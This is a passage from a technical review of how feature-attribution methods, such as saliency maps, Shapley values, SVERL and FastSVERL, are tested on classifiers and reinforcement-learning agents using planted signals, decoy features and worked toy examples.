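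The sign of D's score depends on whether D matches S. If S = 1 but D = 0, seeing D first lowers the estimated probability from 0.5 to 0.1, and conditional masking gives D a score of −0.2 and S a score of 0.7. When S = T = D = 1, the conditional masking scores for the probability of going right are 0.21 for S, 0.41 for T and 0.13 for D. Flipping either S or T would stop the agent from going right, but T scores about twice as high as S because D gives partial information about S and no other feature gives information about T.

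Whether the 0.2 is an error depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Learning that D = 1 helps anyone who knows the policy and the corpus predict whether the agent will act, and the conditional Shapley value measures how much it helps. A program meant to calculate conditional Shapley values has a bug if it returns 0 for D. But anyone who concludes from the 0.2 that the policy uses D is wrong, even though the calculation is correct.

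Conditional scores still contain some information about which feature the policy reads. If D matches S with probability c, D's score at S = D = 1 is (c − 0.5)/2 for an agent that follows S and (1.5 − c)/2 for an agent that follows D. The difference is 1 − c, or 0.1 in this corpus, which is also the difference between the two agents' mean returns. With marginal masking, the scores are 0 and 0.5 respectively for any c, which is another reason to use it when testing whether the policy reads D.

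Marginal masking has the opposite cost, which is that it tests the policy on inputs it may never have met. Suppose D had matched S in every training episode. Let p be the probability that the trained network acts at S = 1, D = 0, and q the probability that it acts at S = 0, D = 1. At S = D = 1, the marginal scores would be

φ_S = (1 + p − q)/4 and φ_D = (1 + q − p)/4

Training does not constrain p or q, because neither observation ever occurs. Yet p and q determine whether S gets 0.5 and D gets 0, the reverse, or each gets 0.25. Networks that behave identically in every episode could have any of these scores. The scores correctly describe the networks as functions, but they may not interest someone who only cares about what the agent will do in episodes like these.

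This problem is milder in the actual corpus because D is wrong a tenth of the time. But when S = 1 is visible, marginal masking still sets D to 0 half the time, five times as often as in training. If the network has learned those cases poorly, its mistakes on them will influence the scores too much.

### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran a planted test on text classifiers, each of which makes one decision per text. They used short film-review sentences, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. To each dataset they added 20% more examples containing invented words that determined the label, in one of three ways:

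- A single word gave the label.
- A word gave the label only if another special word was also present.
- Two words appeared together, and their order gave the label.

They trained BERT, a transformer pretrained on text, and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. On new texts in which only the planted words determined the label, every network was at least 99.7% accurate, while networks trained on the original data scored 50%. Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of proof for images.

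They then measured precision, the share of the planted words that a method ranked first for one-word signals or in the top two for two-word signals. The table gives the lowest and highest precision over the nine combinations of dataset and signal.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector (logits) | 0.38–0.45 | 0.20–0.60 |
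| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline (logits) | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 perturbations, "unknown word" as the mask | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The top two rows use the same gradients. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers, so its gradient is also a list, which has to be reduced to one score. Taking the length of the list worked almost perfectly for BERT, but taking the mean, in which positive and negative entries cancel, missed more than half of the planted words. For integrated gradients on BERT, replacing the zero baseline with BERT's mask token raised precision on the single-word signal in full reviews from 0.59 to 0.99. A result for "gradients" or "integrated gradients" therefore applies only to the configuration tested.

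A method that worked on an easy signal could also do poorly on a harder one. Gradient times input found the single planted word every time in the LSTM, but its precision was only 0.35 on full reviews when the signal needed a second word.

Bastings and colleagues report a single training run, so some of these differences may be specific to the networks they trained. Their answer key is also weaker for two-word signals. In the context version, both words appear in every test example, so a network that ignored the context word would still be 100% accurate. Training texts with only one of the words gave the networks a reason to learn both, but the accuracy checks did not confirm that they had. The LSTM's gradients had a precision of 0.5 on most two-word signals, which could be partly correct if the network used only one of the words. LIME and integrated gradients found both words more often in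 the same networks, which suggests that the networks did respond to both. Deleting the context word and checking whether the prediction changed would have shown whether the networks used it.

### Testing what people say about saliency maps

Researchers who publish saliency maps of game-playing agents usually interpret them too, claiming for instance that the agent has learned to aim for a gap in a wall. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that 11 papers made 46 such claims and gave further experimental evidence for only three of them.

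They tested three hypotheses of this kind on agents they had trained themselves, using versions of the Atari games *Breakout* and *Amidar* that let them change the game state directly. Moving an object in the game produces a picture that the game could have drawn, unlike blurring or greying pixels, which is how many maps are made.

In *Breakout*, saliency maps often highlighted the gap in the brick wall, supposedly because the agent was aiming at it. If so, the highlight should have followed the gap when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways. Instead, the highlight weakened when the gap moved left and strengthened when the gap moved right. In *Amidar*, saliency seemed higher for nearby enemies than for distant ones. But over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, and when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies,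 the correlations were all within 0.07 of zero.

In *Amidar*, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues held the score constant, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. These interventions hardly changed the score's saliency, but they reduced the agent's reward by different amounts. The correlations between changes in saliency and changes in reward were only 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one were not statistically significant.

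The agent did worse when the score was random, so the saliency maps correctly showed that the score affected its actions. They didn't show how much harm a given change would do, because that depends on the return, which a per-decision method isn't designed to measure. Atrey and colleagues take these results as evidence against explaining behaviour with saliency, but the results are strong evidence only against people's interpretations of the maps, and weaker evidence that the maps were wrong.

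### Equally faithful methods that disagree

In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) applied three attribution methods to agents that plan delivery routes for 50 customers: gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those from a reference input. At each step, the agent chooses the next stop, subject to limits such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. Afifi tested the methods by perturbing the customer with the highest attribution and checking whether the agent chose a different stop. With gradients, the choice changed in 46 to 52% of steps, depending on the agent. Averaged over six agents, the rates for the three methods were within two percentage points of each other.

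Yet the methods differed on which constraints mattered. For agents with a standard attention network, gradients assigned about 60% of the credit to capacity and demand. Integrated gradients assigned the largest share, over 40%, to delivery times. DeepLIFT assigned the most to the agent's running state, such as the capacity it had left.

Afifi concludes that equally faithful attributions can give different explanations. But the test perturbed whole customers, changing all of a customer's attributes together. Two methods could pass it equally well and agree on which customer mattered, yet disagree about whether the reason was that customer's demand or delivery time. Finding out which method was right would take a different test, such as a planted one. For example, researchers could build instances where only delivery times affect which route is best, then change demand alone to confirm that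 the trained agent ignores it.

Afifi also repeated the test on networks with random weights. Perturbing the top customer changed the choice in 27% of steps for the untrained attention network and 47% for the trained one. For one of the graph-based networks, the rates were 12% untrained and 49% trained. Some of the apparent success on the attention network therefore did not come from what it had learned.

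### A ball that earns nothing

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built versions of *Pong* that look alike but reward different things. One version has a second ball that earns no reward. In another, hitting the second ball with the paddle also earns a reward. They added up the saliency on each object over 50 frames to get what they call an attention profile.

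Across 50 agents per version, the profiles reflected the rewards, scoring 0.97 on a scale from 0 (no separation between the two groups) to 1 (complete separation). Agents that earned nothing from the second ball concentrated on the first but still gave the second some attention. Beylier and colleagues then put 20 agents from each version through 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with more attention, even after the balls swapped colours. Agents trained with the unrewarded ball still went for it in some trials.

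The trials suggest that the second ball influences the agents' actions and so should get some credit, even though it earns nothing. Someone who called it a decoy because it earns nothing would have marked these profiles wrong. The trials don't quite prove the influence, since a paddle can meet a ball without the agent tracking it. A more direct check would be to move the second ball, keep the rest of the frame fixed, and compare the action probabilities.

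The profiles may also show attention to objects that don't affect the agent's actions. Beylier and colleagues calculated them from the network's last hidden layer, which these agents use both to choose actions and to estimate the return. An object could matter only to the estimate, just as L affects the four-bit agent's value estimate but not its actions.

### A signal that is absent from the input

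In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the bottom-right corner of the training images of sheep, then trained an image classifier to distinguish sheep from cows. The test images had no squares, and the network often classified sheep as cows. For one of these mistakes, the saliency method Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep and did not indicate that the missing square was the cause.

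Bacha and George searched the training data instead. They scored each training image by whether a training step on it would push the network's weights in the same direction as a step on the test image:

score = cos(∇_θ L(test), ∇_θ L(train))

Here L is the loss on an image and ∇_θ is its gradient with respect to the weights. The gradient of this score with respect to the training image's pixels shows which parts of that image matter. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square. Bacha and George report that the square received more credit when a larger share of the training images had it.

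An attribution method can credit a signal for being absent, so their claim that the square was bound to be invisible to any method that looks only at the test image is too strong. For example, when S = 0, the four-bit agent holds because S is absent. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline must give S a score of 0, since S is the same in the input and the baseline. But marginal masking compares S = 0 with a coin flip. The probability of holding rises from 0.5 to 1 when S becomes visible, so S gets 0.5, the full credit. Similarly, a method that compared the sheep photograph with versions that had a red square could correctly highlight the empty corner, as happened with absent watermarks in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. A planted test should therefore include decisions where the signal is absent, and a method will often need a suitable reference to pass them.

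### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of the most popular methods can be no better than guessing at showing how a model responds to a feature. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as saying that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It is narrower than that, and it requires several conditions:

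- The method is complete, as integrated gradients are. If the baseline is a whole distribution, the average output over it takes the place of f(x′).
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.
- The user wants to know how the output changes as feature j varies within a distance δ of its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that range. The proof assumes continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to discrete features with more than a few values.
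- The possible models include ones that combine the behaviour in question near x with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Suppose the user has to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as "the output ignores the feature" and "the output responds to it", from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the probability of correctly accepting the first, and sensitivity the probability of correctly detecting the second, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

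specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, and no use of the scores can beat that trade-off.

The idea of the proof is visible with a single feature. Completeness then forces the score to be f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Let the baseline be the point 0, let x = 1, and consider three models:

| Model | Score at x = 1 | Behaviour near x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f = x | 1 | Rises with slope 1 |
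| f = 2x up to x = ½, then 1 | 1 | Flat |
| f = \|2x − 1\| | 0 | Rises with slope 2 |

The first two models have the same score, but only one responds to small changes in x. The third has a score of zero and responds most strongly. In general, one can keep a model's behaviour near x and change it elsewhere to give the score any value. With more features, one can use models that depend only on feature j, and linearity reduces the problem to one feature. Two models with opposite local behaviour can therefore have the same score, and any rule based on that score gives the same result for both.

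The gradient does distinguish these three models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always succeeds for small enough changes. It can fail for larger changes, as it does for g at S = 1.

The theorem concerns worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ten networks per dataset and applied the attribution methods to 20 examples per network. They found the correct answers by varying one feature at a time and rerunning the model. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at whether the output responded to a feature and which direction of change in the feature would raise the output. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test was hard because it treated each pixel as a feature, and one pixel rarely matters much.

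The theorem does not apply directly to the four-bit agent. A bit has only two values, so the model has no inputs outside the range of interest on which to behave differently. If a policy depends on a single fair bit, the marginal Shapley value is half the difference between the policy's outputs at the bit's two values, and is zero only if the policy ignores the bit. With two bits, the value can be zero even when the policy depends on the bit. For example, suppose an agent observes two independent fair bits and moves with probability ⅓ when both are on, 1 when both are off, and 0 otherwise. When both are on, each bit has a marginal Shapley value of exactly 0, yet switching off either one reduces the probability of moving from ⅓ to 0.

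A planted test is still informative because the experimenter knows from the flip test, independently of the attribution, whether the network responds to the feature, and can count how often the scores agree. The theorem guarantees that misleading networks exist, but not that training often produces them. An experiment can measure how often it does. If a method fails on networks that ordinary training produced, the problem arises in practice. If it passes, the result supports using the method on networks from similar training, although it cannot rule out an exception.

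When a question about a model is specific enough, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering it by running the model repeatedly with changed inputs. For a planted signal and a decoy, this is the flip test, and it needs no attribution method. An agent trained on real data may have thousands of features, with no list of likely ones to check, and testing every combination is impossible. Attribution scores could help in that case by suggesting which features to change first.

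## Outcome-based attribution under test

An outcome-based attribution scores how much an agent's return depends on its access to each feature. Computing this score requires removing the feature, letting the agent act without it and measuring the return. Checking only whether the action changes is not enough, as the example of T showed. For the four-bit agent, a correct method should credit only S.

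### Three ways to attribute return

The simplest method replaces the feature's value in the trained agent's input, without retraining, and runs new episodes. The score is the fall in mean return. The replacement can be a fixed value or a value from another episode, which amounts to shuffling the feature, and the choice affects the score. If the four-bit agent's penalty for a wrong move were 3 instead of 1, replacing S with 0 would make the agent always hold and lower mean return by 0.5. Replacing S with 1 would make it always move and lower mean return by 1.5, and replacing S with a coin flip would lower it by 1.

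Another method trains a new agent without the feature and compares the two agents' returns. It follows the same logic as ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 for testing attributions of image classifiers. They removed the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest, trained a new network on the altered images and measured how far its accuracy fell. For the four-bit agent, retraining without S gives S a score of only 0.1, the value calculated earlier, because the new agent can follow D instead.

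The last method calculates Shapley values over returns. It handles redundant features better, but it requires the mean return for every set of visible features, so the agent has to act with many different parts of its observation missing.

### SVERL's outcome game

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argued that earlier work had applied Shapley values to an agent's policy or its value estimate, and so had left its performance unexplained. They proposed a framework called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), which Beechey and colleagues later extended. In its outcome game, the players are the features, and the payoff v_x(C) is the expected return from observation x when the agent can see only the features in C at x:

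v_x(C) = E_μ[G | the agent starts at x]

μ(a | x′) = π_C(a | x) if x′ = x, and π(a | x′) otherwise

π_C(a | x) = E[π(a | X) given X_C = x_C]

When the agent is at x, the policy μ has access only to the features in C. It then uses π_C, which averages the original policy over the observations that match x on those features. Everywhere else, μ has access to all the features.

At the second junction on the self-driving car's route, for example, the sign points left and gives a distance of 2 miles. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and reaching the destination gives 10, while a right turn takes the car off the map and ends the episode. Turning left returns 9, turning right returns −1, and guessing averages 4, so there are 5 points of credit to assign. If the car follows only the direction, the direction gets all 5. If either the direction or the distance alone is enough to send the car left, each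 gets 2.5.

Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all policies that see only C, π_C has the smallest expected squared difference from the original action probabilities. It imitates the agent most closely, but another policy with the same information may earn more. In the four-bit corpus, an agent that sees only D can earn 2.4 by following it, whereas π_C for D alone earns 2.32. SVERL and retraining would therefore give different scores even if both were computed exactly.

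The formula above uses conditional masking, but it can use marginal masking instead. Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional masking, partly because trained networks tend to use every input to some degree, which makes truly irrelevant features rare "except in contrived examples". A verified decoy is deliberately contrived, so this argument against marginal masking is weak in a planted test.

### Return scores for the four-bit agent

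With marginal masking, a coin flip replaces S whenever S is hidden, which lowers the mean return from 2.5 to 2.0, as before. The fall is the same whether or not T, L or D is visible. Revealing S therefore adds 0.5 at any point in the order, and revealing any other feature adds nothing. The Shapley values are

φ_S = 0.5 and φ_T = φ_L = φ_D = 0

The credits add up to 2.5 − 2.0, as they should. A method that gives L any credit probably fails to distinguish the environment's reward from the information the agent needs. Conditional masking would move 0.16 of the credit for S to D.

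S also scores 0.5 at every observation. If S = 1, hiding it halves the chance of gaining 1, and if S = 0, hiding it creates a 50% chance of losing 1. The score at each observation matches the overall score because each episode has only one decision.

### Hiding a feature at one state or at every state

In longer episodes, the effect of hiding a feature depends on how often it is hidden. Suppose an agent has to pass ten doors, each with a sign showing whether to go left or right. It scores 1 if it passes all ten, and a wrong turn ends the episode with a score of 0. Hiding the sign at one door makes the agent guess there, which lowers its expected score from 1 to 0.5. Hiding all ten signs lowers it to about 0.001. The losses from hiding each sign separately add up to 5, although the agent can lose at most 1.

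Hiding two signs together can also have a larger effect than the sum of hiding each one alone. If the agent had two doors to try and needed to get only one of them right, hiding one sign would not change its chance of success, but hiding both would lower it by 0.25.

The outcome game hides features at one state. For a global score, Beechey and colleagues use π_C at every state, calculate the Shapley values from each starting point and average them over the states that the original agent visits. In the ten-door example this would give 0.90, while rerunning the agent from the first door would give 0.999. The average is lower because many of the visited states have only a few doors left.

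In one of their small gridworlds, the agent observes its x and y coordinates, loses 1 for each step and gets 10 at the goal. The global scores were 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y. But y had a negative score in one square where the agent should go north, because observing y without x made the agent more likely to go east, which was right only in the neighbouring square. They found a similar effect in a taxi simulation. Before pickup, a taxi given the destination but not the passenger's location was more likely to drive the wrong way.

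A signal can therefore have a negative score at some states even when the method is working correctly. A test with a planted signal can require positive scores at every state only if partial information never misleads the agent in that task.

### Two copies of the signal

In the next case, an agent receives two identical bits, S₁ and S₂, instead of S, and there is no bonus from L. The agent moves if either bit is 1 and earns 0.5 on average. The table shows how much return it loses when each method removes one bit or both.

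| Method | Loss for one bit | Loss for both bits |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shuffle across episodes | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Redraw given the other features | 0 | 0.5 |
| Retrain without it | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.5 in total |

Replacing one bit with 0 does not lower the agent's performance because the agent can still read the other bit. The Shapley values split the 0.5 equally between the two bits, as they did for the two items on the car's road sign.

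Shuffling S₁ alone lowers the average reward by 0.25 for a different reason. The agent still moves whenever S₂ = 1, so it misses no gains. But when S₂ = 0, the shuffled S₁ is 1 half the time, which makes the agent move when it should hold. The score measures these false alarms, and it equals the Shapley value only because a wrong move loses as much reward as a right move gains.

A policy that moves only if both bits are 1 would behave identically in training. Replacing one bit with 0 would then reduce performance by the full 0.5, but each bit's Shapley value would still be 0.25. Scores from replacing a single feature can therefore depend heavily on how the policy combines redundant inputs.

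Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, examine the same problem for regression. They compare refitting a model without one feature with redrawing that feature from its distribution given the others. The second score includes a factor of ½. Under squared error, the two scores are equal:

E[ Var( μ(X) | X₋ⱼ ) ]

Here μ(X) is the best prediction from all the features, and X₋ⱼ is every feature except Xⱼ. The score is the variance in the prediction that remains once the other features are known. For a linear model with two normally distributed features, each with variance 1, the score is β²(1 − ρ²), where β is the coefficient of Xⱼ and ρ is the correlation between the features. If β = 1, the score falls from 1 at ρ = 0 to 0.75 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.19 at ρ = 0.9. If the two features are identical, the score is zero whatever their coefficients are.

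Both features can score zero even when they are not interchangeable. Let X₂ be symmetric around zero, let X₁ be its square, and let the outcome depend only on X₁. Removing X₁ does no harm because X₂ determines it, and removing X₂ does no harm because the outcome does not depend on X₂'s sign. The same could happen with an agent that sees both its position and the square of its position.

Du and colleagues consider these zeros correct, because neither feature adds information to the other. To explain where predictive information appears, they propose transforming the features into independent ones, scoring those, and passing the scores back to the original features. Two identical features would then each get the full score. But this method credits features that carry information through correlation, so it would also credit D and is unsuitable for testing what a policy uses. Their results concern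 the best possible regression, not a trained agent, but they match the table's zeros for retraining and redrawing.

### Approximating the scores with FastSVERL

Exact outcome scores require a separate expected return for every set of features at every state. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced FastSVERL, which trains three neural networks to estimate them:

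1. The first network learns π_C. It sees observations with random features hidden and tries to predict the original policy's action probabilities. Many observations look the same once features are hidden, so the best it can do is predict their average.
2. The next network learns expected returns. It takes the current state, the state to explain and the set of visible features, and predicts the return of an agent that is partly blind only at the state to explain.
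3. The last network learns the Shapley values, by minimising the average of [v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ]² over many states and sets C, where the sum runs over the features in C.

FastSVERL then divides any gap between the sum of the scores and the total change in return equally among the features, which can give a decoy undeserved credit. In the four-bit corpus, if the last network underestimated S's score by 0.08 and got the other scores right, the correction would add 0.02 to every feature, including D. A planted test should allow for such small errors.

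Beechey and Şimşek checked the outcome scores in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error of all three networks fell below 0.01. Errors carried over from one network to the next, so networks that learned from approximate values ended up less accurate than those that learned from exact ones.

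An average error below 0.01 is encouraging, but it could hide a serious mistake about one feature. With eight features, if seven scores are perfect and one is off by 0.28, the mean squared error is about 0.01. That error would matter for a signal worth 0.5. Reporting the errors for the planted signal and the decoy separately would show whether this had happened.

The evidence from larger games is weaker. Beechey and Şimşek trained FastSVERL on versions of Mastermind with 24 to 36 features, the largest with at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states. The networks converged reliably, but they explained actions, not returns. Computing exact Shapley values was infeasible, and Beechey and Şimşek note that the training loss does not measure accuracy. A planted signal would help, because the experimenter can know how much it contributes to the return without calculating every other feature's Shapley value.

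### Replacing return with another measure

People often want to explain a habit that has little effect on the return. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, define a behaviour measure as any function that assigns a number to a policy:

m: Π → ℝ

For a car that tailgates, m could be the average probability of not slowing down, over a chosen set of observations in which another vehicle is close ahead. They propose replacing the expected return in SVERL with m, so that a feature's score would measure how much seeing the feature adds to the behaviour. They have not implemented this.

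To apply this change to the four-bit agent, let m be the probability of going right at S = 1, T = 1 minus the probability at S = 1, T = 0. With marginal masking, m is 0 when both S and T are hidden, 0 when only S is visible, 0.5 when only T is visible and 1 when both are visible. T therefore scores 0.75, compared with 0 when the return was attributed. S scores 0.25, and L and D still score 0.

The measure m must be chosen carefully. If it were the average probability of going right over all observations, every feature would score zero, because hiding features changes when this agent goes right, but it still goes right a quarter of the time.

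Such measures can be calculated from a fixed set of observations without running episodes, which avoids the noise in returns. However, Rachum and colleagues point out that a policy may never visit some of those observations, and its actions there may be arbitrary.

### Problems peculiar to agents

Unlike a classifier's mistakes, an agent's mistakes affect what it observes next. For example, a racing car that loses its speed reading might take a bend too fast and end up on the grass. If it never drove on grass in training, it may stay there for the rest of the episode. Hiding the speed causes the lost return, but the size of the loss depends largely on how the policy behaves on grass. Two cars that use the speed in the same way on the road could therefore get very different scores.

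Hiding the speed at only one state limits the damage but does not prevent it, since one bad turn is enough to leave the road. The designer of a synthetic corpus can instead start some training episodes on the grass, so the policy learns to recover.

This also complicates the check on the decoy. An agent may ignore D in every state it normally visits but respond to it on the grass. Shapley values include cases where the agent sees D but not its speed, and D could affect the return in those cases. A nonzero score for D would then be correct, and the experimenter would be wrong to call D unused. The experimenter should run the flip test both on ordinary states and on states that the partly blind agent reaches.

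Retraining avoids running a policy on inputs it wasn't trained to handle, but the new agent may differ from the original in ways other than lacking the feature. Beechey and colleagues warn that training may fail to converge when the agent can see only part of the state. They also note that if the original agent was suboptimal, or did not learn from rewards at all, the new agent solves a different problem. Computing Shapley values this way would require training up to 2ⁿ agents for n features. Feeding the original agent a special "missing" value takes less computation, but without suitable training the agent may not treat that value as missing.

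Returns are also noisy. Over 100 episodes, the four-bit agent's mean return has a standard error of about 0.2, so in separate runs with and without D, D could easily appear to raise or lower the mean return by 0.3. Using the same episodes and random numbers in both runs removes this problem, because an agent that ignores D then takes the same actions in both and the difference in return is zero.

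### News scores in a trading agent

Real applications can have all of these problems at once. In *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, Yerra and Allam (2026) trained an agent to trade 30 US technology and other Nasdaq stocks. A language model rated news about each stock from 1 to 5 for sentiment, risk, confidence and expected volatility. Stocks without recent news got a neutral 3 on every scale. The agent also saw prices, technical indicators, its cash and its holdings. It learned from data for 2013 to 2018 and was tested on data for 2019 to 2023.

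Yerra and Allam then set every news score to 3 during the test, without retraining. The table gives means and standard deviations over 21 training seeds.

| News scores during the test | Cumulative return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Actual scores | 195.0% ± 44.2 | 0.920 ± 0.096 |
| All set to neutral | 190.9% ± 42.6 | 0.907 ± 0.094 |

Hiding the news lowered the return by 4.1 percentage points on average, far less than the differences between seeds. In the one trained agent examined more closely, hiding all the news raised the return from 190.4% to 196.8%, while hiding only the confidence scores lowered it to 185.1%. Anyone who tested only that agent might have concluded that the confidence scores helped and that the news as a whole did harm.

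Comparing each agent with its own masked version measures the effect of hiding news better than the spread between seeds does. If every agent had lost exactly 4.1 points, the effect would be the same for all of them, even though their returns differed by much more. Yerra and Allam therefore made this paired comparison and found no significant differences in Sharpe ratio, with p-values of about 0.25 to 0.31.

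They attribute the odd result for the single agent to noise, and also suggest that hiding the news changes the states the agent visits and disrupts its value estimates. Hiding the news could change those states, but only to a limited extent, because trades in this simulation affect the agent's cash and holdings but not market prices. The value estimates are a less likely cause, because this kind of agent uses them during training, not when it chooses trades.

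The study does not show that the agents ignored the news. Only about 15% of stock-days had non-neutral scores, so hiding the scores left most of the input unchanged. The scores may also have altered many trades whose gains and losses cancelled out. The results for single scores are even harder to interpret because the four scores were strongly correlated (absolute correlations of 0.58 to 0.81), so an agent may have been able to use one in place of another.

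More training seeds would give a better estimate of how much agents differ. But all 21 agents traded through the same five years, so their results cannot show how much the effect of hiding news would vary under other market conditions. In a synthetic market, the experimenter could generate new price histories and measure that variation directly.

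## Where per-decision and outcome-based attribution disagree

Per-decision and outcome-based methods can give the same feature very different scores even when both sets of scores are calculated correctly. The table shows the four-bit agent's Shapley values at S = T = L = D = 1 under marginal masking. The two previous sections derived the action and return scores. The value estimate is S + 4L, so revealing S = 1 raises it by 0.5 on average and revealing L = 1 raises it by 2.

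| Feature | Action (probability of going right) | Return | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| T | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

T gets as much credit as S for the action and none for the return. L gets the most credit for the value estimate, four times as much as S, although the policy never reads L. Conditional masking would give D some credit in every column (0.13, 0.2 and 0.2), but T would still get credit only for the action and L only for the value estimate.

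S has the same score for the return and the value estimate here, but the scores differ when S = 0. The return score stays at 0.5, while the value score becomes −0.5 because the expected reward is lower when S = 0.

### What a change of action is worth

Let π be the agent's policy and π′ the same policy with one feature hidden. Let Q(x, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a at observation x and then follows π. If the observation contains the whole state and there is no discounting, hiding the feature costs

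J(π) − J(π′) = E[ Σₜ Σₐ (π(a | xₜ) − π′(a | xₜ)) × Q(xₜ, a) ]

Here J is the mean return, and the expectation is over episodes in which the partly blind agent acts. This identity is the performance difference lemma from reinforcement learning. The inner brackets contain the change in the agent's action probabilities, which is roughly what a per-decision method measures. Q converts that change into its effect on reward.

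For example, hiding T when S = 1 changes the probabilities of left and right from 0 and 1 to 0.5 each. Left and right have the same Q, so the changes cancel and no return is lost. A per-decision method doesn't use Q. It also usually examines the observations the original agent sees, while the loss of return depends on those the partly blind agent sees.

### Equally good actions

The first junction on the self-driving car's route works like T. Both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the car's expected return is 8 either way. Beechey and colleagues therefore get return scores of zero for both the direction and the distance on the sign. If the car follows only the direction, the direction still scores 0.5 for the turn.

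A similar pattern appears in a small version of Mastermind, where the agent has three guesses to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. Every opening guess is equally good. The empty squares in the bottom row, where the first guess will go, get large positive scores for the agent's choice of AA, but none for the return. The same squares get negative scores for the value estimate, because the agent can expect to lose more points at the start of a game than near its end.

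The disagreement disappears as the game goes on. After the agent guesses AA, a clue that one letter is in the right place leaves two possible codes, AB and BA. This clue scores positively for the next guess and the return, but negatively for the value estimate, because a clue of zero would have left only one possible code. By the last guess, the agent has enough information to identify the code, and the earlier guess and its clues score high for all three.

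Even when one action is clearly best, a score for that action doesn't show which of the others became less likely. In another gridworld, Beechey and colleagues found a square where the x coordinate contributed more than y to the probability of going north, the best move, but the two coordinates contributed equally to the return. Seeing x also made the agent more likely to go east, the worst move, which offset some of the benefit of seeing x.

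### Features that change predictions but not choices

Other features, like L, can affect only the value estimate. Beechey and colleagues built a gridworld in which the best move is north from every square, so neither coordinate can affect what the agent does. Going north gives a return of 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. In a lower square, seeing y reduces the predicted return from 8.5 to 8, so y scores −0.5 for the value estimate. It scores zero for the actual return.

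Attributing an agent's value estimate can also miss features the agent needs. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, a perfect agent always draws, so its value estimate is zero in every position and every square gets an attribution score of zero. But when the opponent has two in a row, the agent has to see those two marks to block the third, so they get the highest return scores on the board. Some studies of power-grid control explained an agent by applying SHAP to its value estimate, and their scores could overstate or understate how much the agent depends on a feature.

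Value scores sometimes match behaviour closely. Beechey and colleagues describe a game in which an agent may re-roll either, both or neither of two dice. After each action, the game ends with probability 0.5, with a reward of 1 if the dice add up to at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. When the dice show 3 and 6, their scores for the value estimate are −0.22 and 0.23. When both show 1, each scores −0.15. In every state, a die has a negative score exactly when the policy re-rolls it.

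Beechey and colleagues suggest that such scores could help an agent decide what to change. This works with dice because the agent can replace a low number. In the four-bit corpus, L = 0 gets a score of −2 for the value estimate, but the agent cannot change L.

### A rare decision that settles the episode

Suppose a car makes 100 decisions on its way to a destination. At one of them, it comes to a fork where a sign shows the correct road. The correct road leads to a reward of 1 and the wrong road to a reward of 0. Seeing the sign raises the probability of taking the correct road from 0.5 to 1. At every decision, the colour of the tarmac also shifts by 0.05 the probability that the car keeps to the left of its lane, but lane position has no effect on the reward.

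| Feature | Average shift in probability | Loss of return when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.5 / 100 = 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Colour of the tarmac | (100 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.05 | 0 |

The average action score is ten times higher for the harmless colour than for the sign that decides the episode. Both averages are correct, but they measure how much a feature affects a typical decision, and the typical decision on this journey doesn't affect the outcome.

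Ranking features by their largest shift instead of their average shift would put the sign first, with 0.5 against 0.05. But the largest shift can belong to a feature that only affects the choice between equally good actions, as T does. Multiplying each shift by the difference in return between the actions would give 0.5 for the sign and zero for the colour, though this requires good estimates of Q. An experimenter who examines a random 20 of the 100 decisions has an 80% chance of missing the fork.

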